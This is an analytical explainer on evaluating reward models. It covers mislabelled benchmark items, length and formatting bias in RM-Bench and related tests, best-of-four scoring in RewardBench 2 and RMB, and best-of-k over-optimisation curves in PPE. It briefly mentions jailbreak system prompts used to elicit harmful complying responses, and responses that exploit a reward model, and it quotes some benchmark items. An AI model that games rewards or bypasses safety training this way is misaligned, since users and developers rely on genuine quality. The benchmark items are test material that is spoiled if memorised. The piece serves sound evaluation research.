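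Wrong labels can also help identify models that have adapted to a benchmark. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which scores highly on RewardBench 2, agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for other reward models. Its 40 million training pairs may overlap with the test items, or its developers may have tuned it towards public benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not tell which because the developers have not released the training data.

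A designer can run a simpler version of this audit before releasing a benchmark. Ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the label was almost as accurate as the full method, and 91.5% of the top 200 items had wrong labels. With only seven models in total, 75% of the top 100 items ranked by simple disagreement had wrong labels, compared with 71% for the fitted curves. Either ranking only shows which items to reread. On hard science questions with expert-written answers, strong models sometimes agreed on a plausible wrong option, so relabelling by majority would have introduced new errors.

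## Separating length and formatting from correctness

Even when a pair is labeled correctly, the length or formatting of its responses can reveal the label. Designers have four main ways to address this. They can match the style of the two responses, test each pair in several combinations of styles, keep only pairs in which style and label conflict, or leave the pairs unchanged and adjust the results statistically. The table shows how two rules that ignore content would score on each kind of test set.

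| Test set | Always pick the more elaborate response | Always pick the plainer response |
|---|---|---|
| Matched styles | 50% | 50% |
| All combinations of styles | 50% overall | 50% overall |
| Only pairs in which the plainer response is the better one | 0% | 100% |
| Original pairs, before any adjustment | share of pairs in which the chosen response is more elaborate | the remaining share |

### Matching the style

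A pair of answers matched for length and formatting tests whether a reward model can recognise an error without stylistic cues. It doesn't test whether the model would still prefer the correct answer if the wrong one looked better. This matters in best-of-n selection, where the candidates often differ in length and formatting.

Testing reward models only on pairs with matched styles can hide large differences between them. In the chat results of Liu and colleagues, Nemotron-340B-Reward scored 75.4% on matched pairs and GRM-Llama3-8B-rewardmodel-ft scored 75.2%. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, their scores were 52.1% and 30.2%.

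### Crossing styles in RM-Bench

RM-Bench tests each pair of correct and incorrect answers in nine combinations of styles. Liu and colleagues start with GPT-4o's usual answers, which are detailed and formatted in Markdown. GPT-4o then removes the Markdown, with instructions not to change the content, and summarises the plain text. This gives three versions of each answer. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect version fills a 3×3 matrix, and Liu and colleagues sort its cells into three levels of difficulty.

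| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed, plain text | Rejected: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed, plain text** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The top right cell of the Schrödinger's cat item pairs a 19-word answer that correctly names superposition with a long answer that incorrectly names entanglement but has a heading and bold type. In the bottom left cell, the correct answer has the heading and bold type.

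Each level covers three cells, so the mean of the three accuracies is also the mean of all nine cells. For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model overall in the first results, it is

$$\frac{89.0 + 74.7 + 46.6}{3} = 70.1$$

where the numbers are its Easy, Normal and Hard accuracies. Each of these is in turn an average over four domains, which count equally despite their different sizes.

### The 2024 results

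The table breaks the Skywork model's scores down by domain, in per cent.

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 | 69.5 |
| Mathematics | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 | 60.6 |
| Code | 75.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 | 54.5 |
| Safety | 97.7 | 96.1 | 93.4 | 95.7 |
| All four | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |

In mathematics, the model preferred the correct solution in 66% of the comparisons with matched styles, so it had some ability to tell right from wrong. When the wrong solution had the more elaborate style (Hard), it preferred the correct one only 28.4% of the time, well below the 50% expected from chance. That is 59 points lower than when the correct solution had the more elaborate style (Easy), although the underlying solutions are the same.

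The overall Hard accuracy of 46.6% understates the problem because it includes the safety domain. Safety pairs usually compare a refusal with a substantive answer, and the model detects that difference in any style. Its Hard accuracy averages 31% across the other domains.

Other models also had trouble with Hard, where only ten of the 36 models in the full results scored above 50%. The most extreme was a 13-billion-parameter Tulu model trained on Chatbot Arena votes from 2023, which scored 87.0% on Easy, 54.2% on Normal and 15.5% on Hard. A rule that picked the more elaborate response, and guessed when the two were equally elaborate, would score 100%, 50% and 0%. The model's training labels were users' choices, so it may have learned what those users liked without learning to find errors.

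A separate score for correctness doesn't necessarily distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Nemotron-340B-Reward rates both correctness and verbosity, and Liu and colleagues plotted the two ratings for concise and detailed plain-text answers. Correct answers had clearly higher correctness ratings than wrong ones only in the safety domain. In mathematics and code, the ratings of right and wrong answers largely overlapped.

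The 2024 chat scores are not strictly comparable with later ones. The 2024 accuracies are consistent with a set of 183 prompts with three comparisons each. In *BiasReducer*, a method for making reward models less sensitive to surface cues, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) report chat accuracies consistent with a smaller set of 129 prompts. They also weight RM-Bench's Hard accuracy by the number of pairs, whereas the original RM-Bench paper weights the domains equally. For InternLM2-7B-Reward, the choice of weighting alone changes the result from 46.9% to 58.3%.

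### A rule that prefers the plainer answer

Hard accuracy measures resistance to elaborate wrong answers, but it isn't enough on its own, because a model can score well on it without judging correctness. A rule that always prefers the plainer style, and guesses when the styles match, would score 100% on Hard, higher than any reward model tested. It would score 50% on Normal and 0% on Easy, where the correct answer is always more elaborate, for an average of 50%.

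Some real models have the same tendency. The table compares two of them, InternLM2-20B-Reward and a Tulu model, with the rule and the Skywork model on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 | 60.6 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 64.9 | 68.2 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| Tulu 2.5 13B, trained on the Nectar dataset | 32.1 | 47.8 | 63.6 | 47.8 |
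| Always prefer the plainer style | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

InternLM2-20B and the Tulu model have similar Hard accuracies, but only InternLM2 shows any ability to recognise a wrong solution. The Tulu model did slightly worse than chance when both answers had the same style, and its Hard accuracy comes from a preference for plain answers. On Hard accuracy alone, it would look far better than the Skywork model, although Skywork was right more often overall.

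The same problem affects the top of the ranking. Across all four domains, the three models with the highest Hard accuracies (69.6%, 69.4% and 59.2%) scored lower on Easy than on Hard. Their Normal accuracies were between 61% and 68%, compared with 74.7% for Skywork.

A method for removing style bias can raise Hard accuracy without making the reward model better at recognising errors. *Patterning in Practice* reweighted the training pairs for a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B to raise its performance on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons at the expense of the Easy ones. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0, while the average fell by 0.4. The model now depended less on style, which is useful in itself, but it was right about as often as before. A version with separate targets for each domain gained 10.2 points on Hard and lost 5.6 on Easy, raising the average by 1.7. However,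 it lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2, which was not used to choose the weights.

A developer needs all three accuracies. Their average shows how often the model is right when style favours each side equally. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy shows how strongly style affects the model's choices, and in which direction.

### How judges reached 99.7% on RM-Bench pairs

*JudgeProfile* (September 2026) shows what can happen when a test uses only one cell of the matrix. In the study, 21 LLM judges compared pairs of responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, level of detail and correctness. A logistic regression fitted to labelled training pairs then set the weight of each attribute. On the RM-Bench pairs, changing only these weights raised the judges' average agreement with the labels from 65.1% to 94.4%. Four judges reached 99.7%, or one mistake each in 286 test pairs.

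According to the appendix, all of these pairs set a concise, plain chosen response against a detailed rejected response in Markdown, which is the top right cell of the matrix. The longer response was correct in only 3.8% of cases, so always picking the shorter one would score about 96%. The regression could reach nearly the same score by favoring brevity and plain formatting, and *JudgeProfile* offers this as a plausible explanation.

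Two other results support this. Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy rose from 29.7% to 94.1%, although its ratings contained no more information about correctness than before. When the same procedure learned weights for JudgeBench, where correct and incorrect responses have similar lengths, average accuracy fell by 2.35 points. Kimi-K3, one of the four judges that had reached 99.7%, fell from 93.5% to 80.5% on JudgeBench.

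The 99.7% is therefore poor evidence that the judges can find subtle errors. A simple check would be to apply the weights learned from this cell to the other eight. If the weights mostly reward brevity, accuracy should fall sharply in the Easy cells.

### What restyling changes besides style

Crossing style with correctness works as intended only if restyling a response changes nothing but its style. RM-Bench's average token counts suggest that restyling often changes other things too. Each cell of the table gives the average for chosen responses, then for rejected ones.

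| Domain | Concise | Detailed, plain text | Detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 / 40 | 351 / 406 | 423 / 489 |
| Safety | 25 / 29 | 172 / 183 | 385 / 438 |
| Mathematics | 319 / 321 | 500 / 504 | 720 / 720 |
| Code | 503 / 488 | 628 / 623 | 664 / 658 |

In chat, the detailed wrong answers are about 16% longer than the detailed correct ones, with or without Markdown. Two of the three Normal cells are therefore not closely matched in length, and a preference for shorter answers should raise accuracy in them. This may partly explain why SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, which leans towards plain answers, had the highest Normal accuracy in chat, at 82.7%, but scored only 52.3% in mathematics and 50.2% in code. The model may also be better at recalling facts than at mathematics.

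The strength of the test also varies between domains. A concise chat answer is about a ninth as long as a detailed one, but a concise code answer is four fifths as long, because the program takes up most of the space. So a smaller gap between Easy and Hard in code may not mean that a reward model is less biased there.

Removing the Markdown evidently removed content too. The average mathematics solution fell from 720 tokens to 500, and safety responses lost more than half their length, far more than asterisks and heading marks could account for. In the Schrödinger's cat item, the correct Markdown answer describes the radioactive atom, the Geiger counter and the poison, but the plain-text version leaves them out. If a reward model scores the Markdown version higher, the reason may be the formatting or the fuller explanation.

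Summarising a wrong answer can also remove its error, in which case both responses in the comparison are correct and the label has no basis. Liu and colleagues describe checks of the original responses but mention no further check after restyling. The problem can occur wherever the rejected response is concise, which includes two Easy cells and one Normal cell but no Hard cells.

Hard accuracy has the opposite weakness. Two of its three cells use a concise chosen response, and a summary of a correct answer can leave out something the user asked for. Land and Bikel's audit found such omissions in some of the chat pairs.

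A designer who crosses styles should therefore have someone check all six versions. It would also help to restyle only the correct answer and then insert the same error into each version, so that the correct and incorrect answers in each style differ only in that error.

### Testing one change at a time

RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown. Liu and colleagues mention other biases it misses, such as a Tulu reward model's strong preference for responses that contain code with no explanation. They also suspect that certain phrases, such as "think step by step", can raise a score. Two other benchmarks cover a wider range of cues by changing responses in one way at a time.

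A benchmark designer can rewrite an existing item, keep its label and check whether the reward model's preference changes. Wu and colleagues did this with RewardBench items to make reWordBench. The method works on almost any existing benchmark, and a drop in accuracy points directly to the feature that changed. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses reWordBench to compare training methods, sorts the rewrites into three families. One targets code, mathematics and safety prompts, where particular artefacts can bias a reward model.

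Accuracy alone can miss some of the damage from a rewrite. Suppose a reward model gets 80 of 100 pairs right. After the rewrite, it gets 8 of those 80 wrong but 8 of the other 20 right. Its accuracy is still 80%, although 16 of its verdicts changed. Counting changed verdicts as well would reveal this.

Rewriting can also introduce errors. Wu and colleagues used language models for some changes, including the paraphrases, and checked only a small sample by hand, so they can't guarantee that every paraphrase kept the original meaning. A careless change of wording can easily break a mathematical solution or a program. Where a verifier exists, running it again after the rewrite would catch most of these errors.

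*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) introduced JudgeBiasBench, which adds a particular bias to a response and measures the effect on the verdict. Seven of its subsets concern superficial quality: length, authority, beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness. Both LLM judges and models that output scores, including recent large ones, showed substantial bias. Training with examples of the biases reduced several of them, but the paper still describes the problem as far from solved.

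### Selecting pairs in which style and preference conflict

Rewriting can damage a response, so a designer may prefer to search existing data for pairs in which the plainer response won. *BiasReducer* does this with 140,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. It keeps English, single-turn conversations that don't involve code and have a clear winner. The voter must have preferred the shorter response, and the other must be at least 1.3 times as long and use at least as much Markdown. A sample of 1,000 such pairs forms the Arena-StyleConflict set.

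These responses are unedited, so they contain no artifacts from rewriting and differ in the ways that real answers do. However, the labels are users' preferences, and a user may have chosen the shorter answer for its brevity, tone or accuracy.

Selecting pairs in which the shorter response won the vote also raises the share of mistaken votes. Suppose the longer response is better in 60% of pairs, and a random quarter of votes are wrong. The shorter response then wins rightly in 0.40 × 0.75 = 30% of all pairs and wrongly in 0.60 × 0.25 = 15%. A third of the votes in the conflict set are therefore wrong, and a perfect reward model would score only 67%.

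The plainer-style rule would score 100% on the same set, because the set contains only pairs in which the shorter response won. Adding a second sample of 1,000 pairs in which the longer response won would fix this, since the rule would score 0% on that sample and 50% overall. Comparing scores on the two samples would serve the same purpose as comparing Easy and Hard.

*BiasReducer* tested five unmodified reward models on three benchmarks of style bias. The table gives their accuracies as percentages, with the four RM-Bench domains weighted equally.

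| Reward model | RM-Bench, Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench, seven subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9 | 22.9 | 73.9 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 46.9 | 50.7 | 57.8 |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 46.0 | 34.1 | 70.1 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 44.4 | 36.2 | 70.1 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 20.3 | 63.2 |

The three tests don't measure the same thing. The Skywork model is the best of the five on RM-Bench and JudgeBiasBench but agrees with fewer than a quarter of the votes in Arena-StyleConflict. InternLM2 has the best score on the votes and the worst on JudgeBiasBench. Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models penalise long answers to mathematics questions, and three of the five they tested were larger or smaller versions of this Skywork model. If this 1.7-billion-parameter version does the same, it penalises long answers in mathematics but favours longer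 responses in chat, and a single figure for "length bias" would describe neither behaviour.

Editing the models raised their scores on all three tests, by an average of 18 points on Arena-StyleConflict. A growing preference for short answers would also raise that score, so the improvement is hard to interpret without pairs in which the longer response is better.

### Adjusting for style afterwards

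A statistical adjustment leaves the pairs as they are and estimates what the result would have been if the styles had been equal. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by users' votes, and LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a version of the ranking that controls for length and Markdown. The post opens with the question of why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low, and the ranking changed when the control was applied. Liu and colleagues took RM-Bench's two style features from this work.

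One way to make such an adjustment is to add a style term to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \beta\,(s_A - s_B)\big)$$

θ is the strength of each language model, s measures a style feature of its response, such as length, and β is the effect of that feature on the votes. Fitting the formula to many votes estimates θ and β together. The values of θ then rank the models as if their responses had the same style.

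Suppose model A wins 60% of its contests with model B, which is a log-odds of 0.41. If A writes longer answers and the style term accounts for 0.30 of this, the remaining 0.11 gives A an adjusted win rate of 53%.

The same idea can estimate how accurate a reward model would be on pairs with equal styles. RM-Bench allows a rough test of this estimate because it also measures that accuracy directly. In mathematics, the Skywork model's accuracy is 87.6% in Easy comparisons and 28.4% in Hard ones, which correspond to log-odds of 1.95 and −0.93. If style helps the model in Easy comparisons exactly as much as it hurts in Hard ones, its log-odds on equal-style pairs would be the midpoint, 0.51, or an accuracy of 62.6%.

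| Domain | Estimated from Easy and Hard | Measured on matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Mathematics | 62.6% | 65.9% |
| Code | 54.1% | 56.9% |

The estimates are three to five points too low but rank the domains correctly. The conditions are favourable, however, because every answer appears on both the plainer and the more elaborate side. In an ordinary benchmark where the chosen response is nearly always longer, hardly any pairs show how the model behaves at equal length, so the estimate depends on the formula being right.

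Length-controlled AlpacaEval makes a similar correction to an LLM judge's win rates, but only for length. Liu and colleagues compared policies' win rates with and without this correction. The policies that gained most from it tended to be trained with reward models that were good at scoring a concise correct answer above a detailed wrong one.

Each style feature added to the control increases the risk of removing real quality along with style. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended Arena's control to the number of emoji and to five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. They warn that positive sentiment may be related to answer quality in ways that can't be detected from the data. If better models also write more warmly, the formula can attribute to tone some votes that were due to content. A controlled rewrite avoids this problem because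 the designer chooses which responses get the warmer tone.

### When readers want the longer answer

Style is arguably part of quality. LMSYS makes this point about its own style control, noting that people care about how an answer is written as well as what it contains. A numbered list can make instructions easier to follow, and a longer answer may include a warning that the short one omits. A reward model that gave no credit for these differences would be poorly suited to training a chatbot.

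Work on training policies supports part of the objection. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, compared ways of shortening responses during reinforcement learning. Two existing methods build a length term into the reward. When they cut responses by about 30%, they kept only 68% to 76% of the improvement from training without length control. Weng and colleagues instead gave a small bonus for brevity only to responses of above-average quality for the prompt. This kept 98% to 102% of the improvement at a similar length. Much of the text was evidently padding, but penalising length without regard to quality also removed useful material.

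A correctness benchmark doesn't have to penalise reward models for preferring detailed or formatted answers. Fein and colleagues say that verbosity alone should never make a reward model prefer an incorrect answer, which is a suitable standard for length. A model that meets it can still prefer the longer of two correct answers.

RM-Bench's matrix also allows for a preference for detail and formatting. Suppose a reward model adds c points for a correct answer, 1 point for a detailed one and 1 more for Markdown. With c = 3, a concise correct answer beats a detailed wrong answer in Markdown by 3 points to 2, and the model gets all nine cells right. With c = 1.5, it fails only in the top right cell, which compares those two answers, and its Hard accuracy is 67%. With c = 0.5, it fails in every Hard cell but still gets all the Easy and Normal ones right. The test therefore measures whether style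 can outweigh an error, and how much style that takes.

Making a reward model less sensitive to style doesn't have to make a policy trained with it worse. *BiasReducer* trained each of two small policies twice, once with an edited version of RM-Mistral-7B and once with an unedited version, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the quality of their responses from 1 to 10. With the edited version, Qwen3-4B wrote 285 words on average instead of 331, and its rating rose from 4.29 to 4.53. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 291 words instead of 318, and its rating barely changed (4.01 compared with 4.02).

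The objection is strongest when a short answer can't fulfill the request, as with RM-Bench's one-sentence whitepaper. A benchmark that labels such an answer as better is testing the wrong thing. Designers can avoid this by comparing responses in different styles only on questions that a short answer can settle, such as which quantum effect Schrödinger's cat illustrates. For other tasks, they can state the required length and format in the prompt and make sure both responses comply.

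## Choosing one correct answer among several

A reward model that guesses gets half of all pairs right, even when the benchmark balances their styles. Pairwise comparison also differs from best-of-n selection, where a correct response has to outscore every alternative. Some benchmarks therefore compare one chosen response with several rejected ones, and the model passes an item only if it scores the chosen response above all of them. With three rejected responses, a model that guesses passes 25% of items.

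The format is now common. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied user preferences, reports both pairwise accuracy and this stricter measure. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) tests its models on RewardBench 2 and RMB, two earlier benchmarks that use the format.

### From one comparison to three

Suppose each item has one chosen response and three rejected ones, and a reward model scores the chosen response above a single rejected response in 90% of comparisons. If the three comparisons in an item were independent, the chosen response would win all three with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%. But all three use the same score for the chosen response, so when that score is unusually low, the chosen response tends to lose several comparisons at once. This positive correlation concentrates the losses in fewer items, so the share of items in which the chosen response wins all three is between 72.9% and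 90%. It would reach 90% only if the chosen response always won or lost all three comparisons together.

A simple distribution shows the effect. Suppose wrong answers get scores spread evenly between 0 and 10. The correct answer scores above 10 in 80% of items and exactly 5 in the other 20%, where each comparison is a coin toss. The two accuracies are then

$$\text{pairwise} = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 90\%, \qquad \text{best of four} = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5^3 = 82.5\%$$

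The same correlation appears with random guessing. If the correct response's comparisons with the other three were independent coin tosses, it would win all of them 12.5% of the time. But a model that assigns random scores is right 25% of the time, because each of the four responses is equally likely to score highest.

The next table assumes that the scores of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, with a higher average for correct answers.

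| Pairwise accuracy | Best of four, if comparisons were independent | Best of four, with bell-curve scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 70% | 34.3% | 47% |
| 80% | 51.2% | 61% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 78% |
| 95% | 85.7% | 88% |

Having reward models choose the correct answer from four responses instead of two lowers scores and spreads them out, even if the responses are no harder to judge. Two models that score 70% and 90% on pairs are 31 points apart on sets of four.

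Pairwise accuracy doesn't fully determine best-of-n accuracy, which is the stricter score. On a video benchmark in *You Only Judge Once* (2026), R1-Reward and MM-RLHF-Reward had similar pairwise accuracies of 68.4% and 67.0%, but their best-of-n accuracies were 44.8% and 36.6%. One possible reason is that their errors clustered differently. In 100 items with three comparisons each, 30 wrong comparisons could all fall in 10 items, giving a best-of-n accuracy of 90%, or be spread over 27 items, giving 73%.

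### The six domains of RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues gave each item in five of RewardBench 2's six domains one chosen and three rejected responses. Items in the sixth domain, Ties, have varying numbers of each. The benchmark contains 1,865 items, with responses from 20 models or from people.

| Domain | Items | Chosen response | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | accurate | contain factual errors |
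| Precise Instruction Following (Precise IF) | 160 | meets an added constraint | miss the constraint |
| Math | 183 | reaches the correct answer | reach a wrong answer |
| Safety | 450 | declines all or part of the request | comply |
| Focus | 495 | answers the prompt | answer altered versions of the prompt |
| Ties | 102 | several equally correct answers | incorrect answers |

In one Precise IF item, the user asks for the root meaning of "politics" and wants an emoji at the end of every sentence. All four responses trace the word to the Greek *politikos*, but only the chosen one ends every sentence with an emoji. A reward model that scores only the explanation has no good basis for picking it.

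The Safety prompts come from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should decline at least in part. Malik and colleagues left out contested categories, such as subjective questions and requests that treat the model as human. Most recent models declined the remaining requests correctly, so they produced few natural wrong answers. To get more, the researchers added less careful models to the pool and used system prompts that bypass a model's safety training.

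Reward models can favor responses from related language models, which is a reason to use many generators. When reward models scored responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, each tended to rank the output of its own base model, or of closely related models, higher than other reward models did. In a set of four responses, this bias could push a wrong answer to the top. Precise IF avoids the problem because all four responses to a prompt come from the same model.

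The total is an unweighted average of the six domain scores, so each item in a small domain counts for more. One Ties item can move the total by 0.16 points and one Focus item by 0.03.

### Results at launch

The table shows selected 2025 launch results, in per cent. The Gemini, Claude and GPT models are LLM judges, and the others are reward models.

| Model | Precise IF | Math | Factuality | Ties | Focus | Safety | Average |
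|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.3 | 81.1 | 65.7 | 83.4 | 86.7 | 90.9 | 77.2 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 37.2 | 69.9 | 78.5 | 83.2 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 76.7 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 41.9 | 69.9 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 90.3 | 96.4 | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 76.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54.4 | 75.0 | 73.3 | 67.2 | 92.1 | 90.3 | 75.4 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 41.9 | 66.1 | 65.7 | 66.3 | 76.6 | 82.2 | 66.5 |
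| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 78.2 | 72.9 | 86.2 | 64.9 |

The four highest averages are within a point of each other, but the models' scores in individual domains differ widely. Claude Opus 4 is 17 points ahead of Gemini on Factuality and 13 behind on Precise IF. A developer who needs a reward model for one kind of task should compare scores in that domain instead of averages.

Precise IF was the weakest domain for every model in the table. Of the 25 models in the published ranking, only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on it, and the best dedicated reward model, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, reached 45.0%. Some of the difficulty may come from wrong labels, because Land and Bikel flagged 21% of these items in their audit. The domain is also small, so a difference of four or five points between two models could easily be due to chance.

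Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original benchmark. Much of this drop could come from choosing among four answers instead of two. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B as a judge on both benchmarks, leaving out the Ties subset. It averaged 82.4% on RewardBench's pairs and 57.0% on RewardBench 2. If scores follow a bell curve, a pairwise accuracy of 82.4% corresponds to about 65% on sets of four. By this rough estimate, 17 of the 25 points come from the extra options and 8 from harder material.

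### When several answers are equally correct

"Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. A reward model should score all of them above "brown", but it has no good reason to score "red" far above "green". The Ties set tests both requirements. Its score combines an accuracy, which requires every correct answer to score higher than every incorrect one, with a check on margins. If the margin between correct and incorrect answers is the gap between the lowest correct score and the highest incorrect one, the check is

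$$\min(\text{correct}) - \max(\text{incorrect}) > \max(\text{correct}) - \min(\text{correct})$$

The table applies both parts to invented scores for three correct colors and one incorrect one.

| Model | Red | Green | Violet | Brown | All correct answers above brown? | Gap to brown | Spread of correct answers | Margin check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 | yes | 2.6 | 0.4 | pass |
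| B | 6.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | yes | 0.5 | 3.5 | fail |
| C | 6.0 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | no | −0.2 | 4.2 | fail |

In best-of-n selection, model B would do little harm, because it would still choose a correct color whenever one was available. In reinforcement learning, it would reward "red" much more than "violet", and the policy could learn to answer "red" every time. Ordinary accuracy on one chosen response would not reveal this.

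Guessing rarely succeeds on Ties. With seven correct and seven incorrect answers, random scores would rank every correct answer above every incorrect one once in 3,432 attempts. A model that scored at random would therefore average about 21% on the whole benchmark instead of 25%.

### Lists of winners and losers in RMB

Lists can also vary in length. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2024) uses real user prompts covering 49 scenarios, with responses from 14 models. GPT-4 Turbo named up to five features of a good response to each prompt, then graded each response from 1 to 5 by how many of them it had. A response could be the winner of a list if at least two other responses to the same prompt had lower grades. This produced 2,109 lists for helpfulness and 1,677 for harmlessness.

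For M lists, where list i has a winner w and P losers, the accuracy is

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\prod_{j=1}^{P_i} g(w_i, l_{ij})$$

Here g is 1 if the model prefers the winner to loser j and 0 otherwise, so one lost comparison makes the product zero.

Models scored about 17.5 points lower on average on the lists than on RMB's pairs. List scores also varied more between models, with the standard deviation rising from 7.6 to 12.1 points for helpfulness and from 6.9 to 13.2 for harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues conclude that lists distinguish between models better. But the way lists are scored would widen the spread anyway, and RMB has only about a fifth as many helpfulness lists as pairs, so each list score is less precise. For helpfulness, the two formats ranked models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

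For harmlessness the correlation was only 0.65, but two odd results may have affected it. Two judges trained to critique responses each scored exactly the same on lists as on pairs (61.4% for one and 57.8% for the other), while every other model scored lower on lists. A reporting error seems the more likely explanation, because a judge must get at least two comparisons right to be correct on a list. Zhou and colleagues instead see the results as a sign of such models' potential.

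LLM judges lost more points than reward models when the test moved from pairs to lists, especially on harmlessness (22.2 against 15.8). The judges compared the winner with each loser separately, so one random error could make them fail the whole list. A reward model scores the winner once and reuses that score in every comparison, so its errors are correlated. Some judges also gave neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their safety policies.

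RMB primarily tests preferences, and a losing response may contain no error. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4's labels on 75.4% of sampled helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of harmlessness pairs.

### Best-of-k curves in PPE

A fixed set of four responses shows whether a reward model can find the correct one, but not what happens as the number of candidates grows. Frick and colleagues measured this with the 32 responses that PPE holds for each prompt. They draw a random set S of k responses, let the reward model R̂ pick its favorite, and check the pick with a verifier g, which returns 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. The expected result is

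$$\text{score}(k) = \mathbb{E}_{S_k}\Big[g\big(\arg\max_{s \in S_k} \hat{R}(s)\big)\Big]$$

Plotting this score for every k from 1 to 32 gives a best-of-k curve. At k = 1 there is only one response to pick, so the score is the generator's success rate. Random selection stays at that level for every k. A perfect reward model succeeds whenever the set contains at least one correct response, so its curve never falls.

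A real reward model's curve can rise and then fall. Suppose 50% of responses are correct, 45% are ordinary mistakes, and 5% are wrong in a way that earns a very high reward. The reward model scores correct responses above ordinary mistakes, but scores the last 5% above both. It picks a correct response from a set of k responses only if the set contains at least one correct response and none from that 5%, which has probability 0.95^k − 0.45^k.

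| Number of responses (k) | Random picker | This reward model | Perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| 4 | 50% | 77% | 94% |
| 8 | 50% | 66% | over 99% |
| 16 | 50% | 44% | over 99% |
| 32 | 50% | 19% | over 99% |

A larger set of responses is more likely to contain a correct one, but also more likely to contain a wrong one that the reward model scores highly. Beyond four responses, the second effect outweighs the first. This is over-optimization, where selecting harder for reward makes the actual results worse.

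The same reward model has a pairwise accuracy of 90%, because one wrong response in ten is an exploit. On items with one correct and three wrong responses, it would score 72.9%, since its errors are independent here. Neither figure would lead a reader to expect it to do worse than random picking at k = 32. More generally, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows in theory that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small loss of true reward.

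Frick and colleagues found that on MBPP-Plus, PPE's programming benchmark, many reward models selected correct programs less often as the sample grew. A preference for length could be one cause, since incorrect programs in that set are usually longer and the longest program in a larger sample tends to be longer.

They summarize each curve with three numbers. The maximum score is the highest point on the curve, and the end score is its value at k = 32. In the example, the score falls from a maximum of 77% to an end score of 19%, which shows over-optimization. The third number is the average squared difference between the correctness of the pick and that of the best available response. Since correctness is either 0 or 1, this equals the share of draws in which the reward model picked a wrong response when a correct one was available, averaged over all values of k.

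Best-of-k curves are closer to actual use than fixed sets of four, because the sample can contain any number of correct responses. But they are harder to compare across generators, since each curve's starting point depends on how often the generator is right. Like PPE's pairs, they need a verifier.

### When all the wrong answers share a cue

Adding wrong answers makes a shortcut less useful only if those answers differ in the cue the shortcut relies on. Suppose the chosen response is longer than a given rejected one in 80% of comparisons. If the lengths are independent and normally distributed, a rule that picks the longest of four responses scores 61%. If the three rejected responses in each item have the same length, the rule still scores 80%, which looks better than the same score on pairs because chance has fallen from 50% to 25%.

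In every item of RewardBench 2's Safety set, the chosen response declines at least part of the request and the three rejected responses comply, so refusal is itself a cue to the correct answer. For example, one prompt asks for instructions for a homemade tattoo gun, and only the chosen response refuses. A reward model that always preferred refusals could pass most of the 450 items without assessing the danger. The original RewardBench could detect such a model because it had 250 items in which the refusal was the wrong answer.

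The wrong answers can also share a mistake. One Math item asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct answer is an acute scalene triangle, but all three rejected responses call it obtuse, even though none of its angles exceeds 90°. A reward model that detects this one error can reject all three, so the second and third wrong answers add little to the test.

A designer can avoid both problems by choosing rejected responses that differ from one another. For a factual question, one rejected response could be shorter than the chosen response, one longer and one similar in length, each with a different error.

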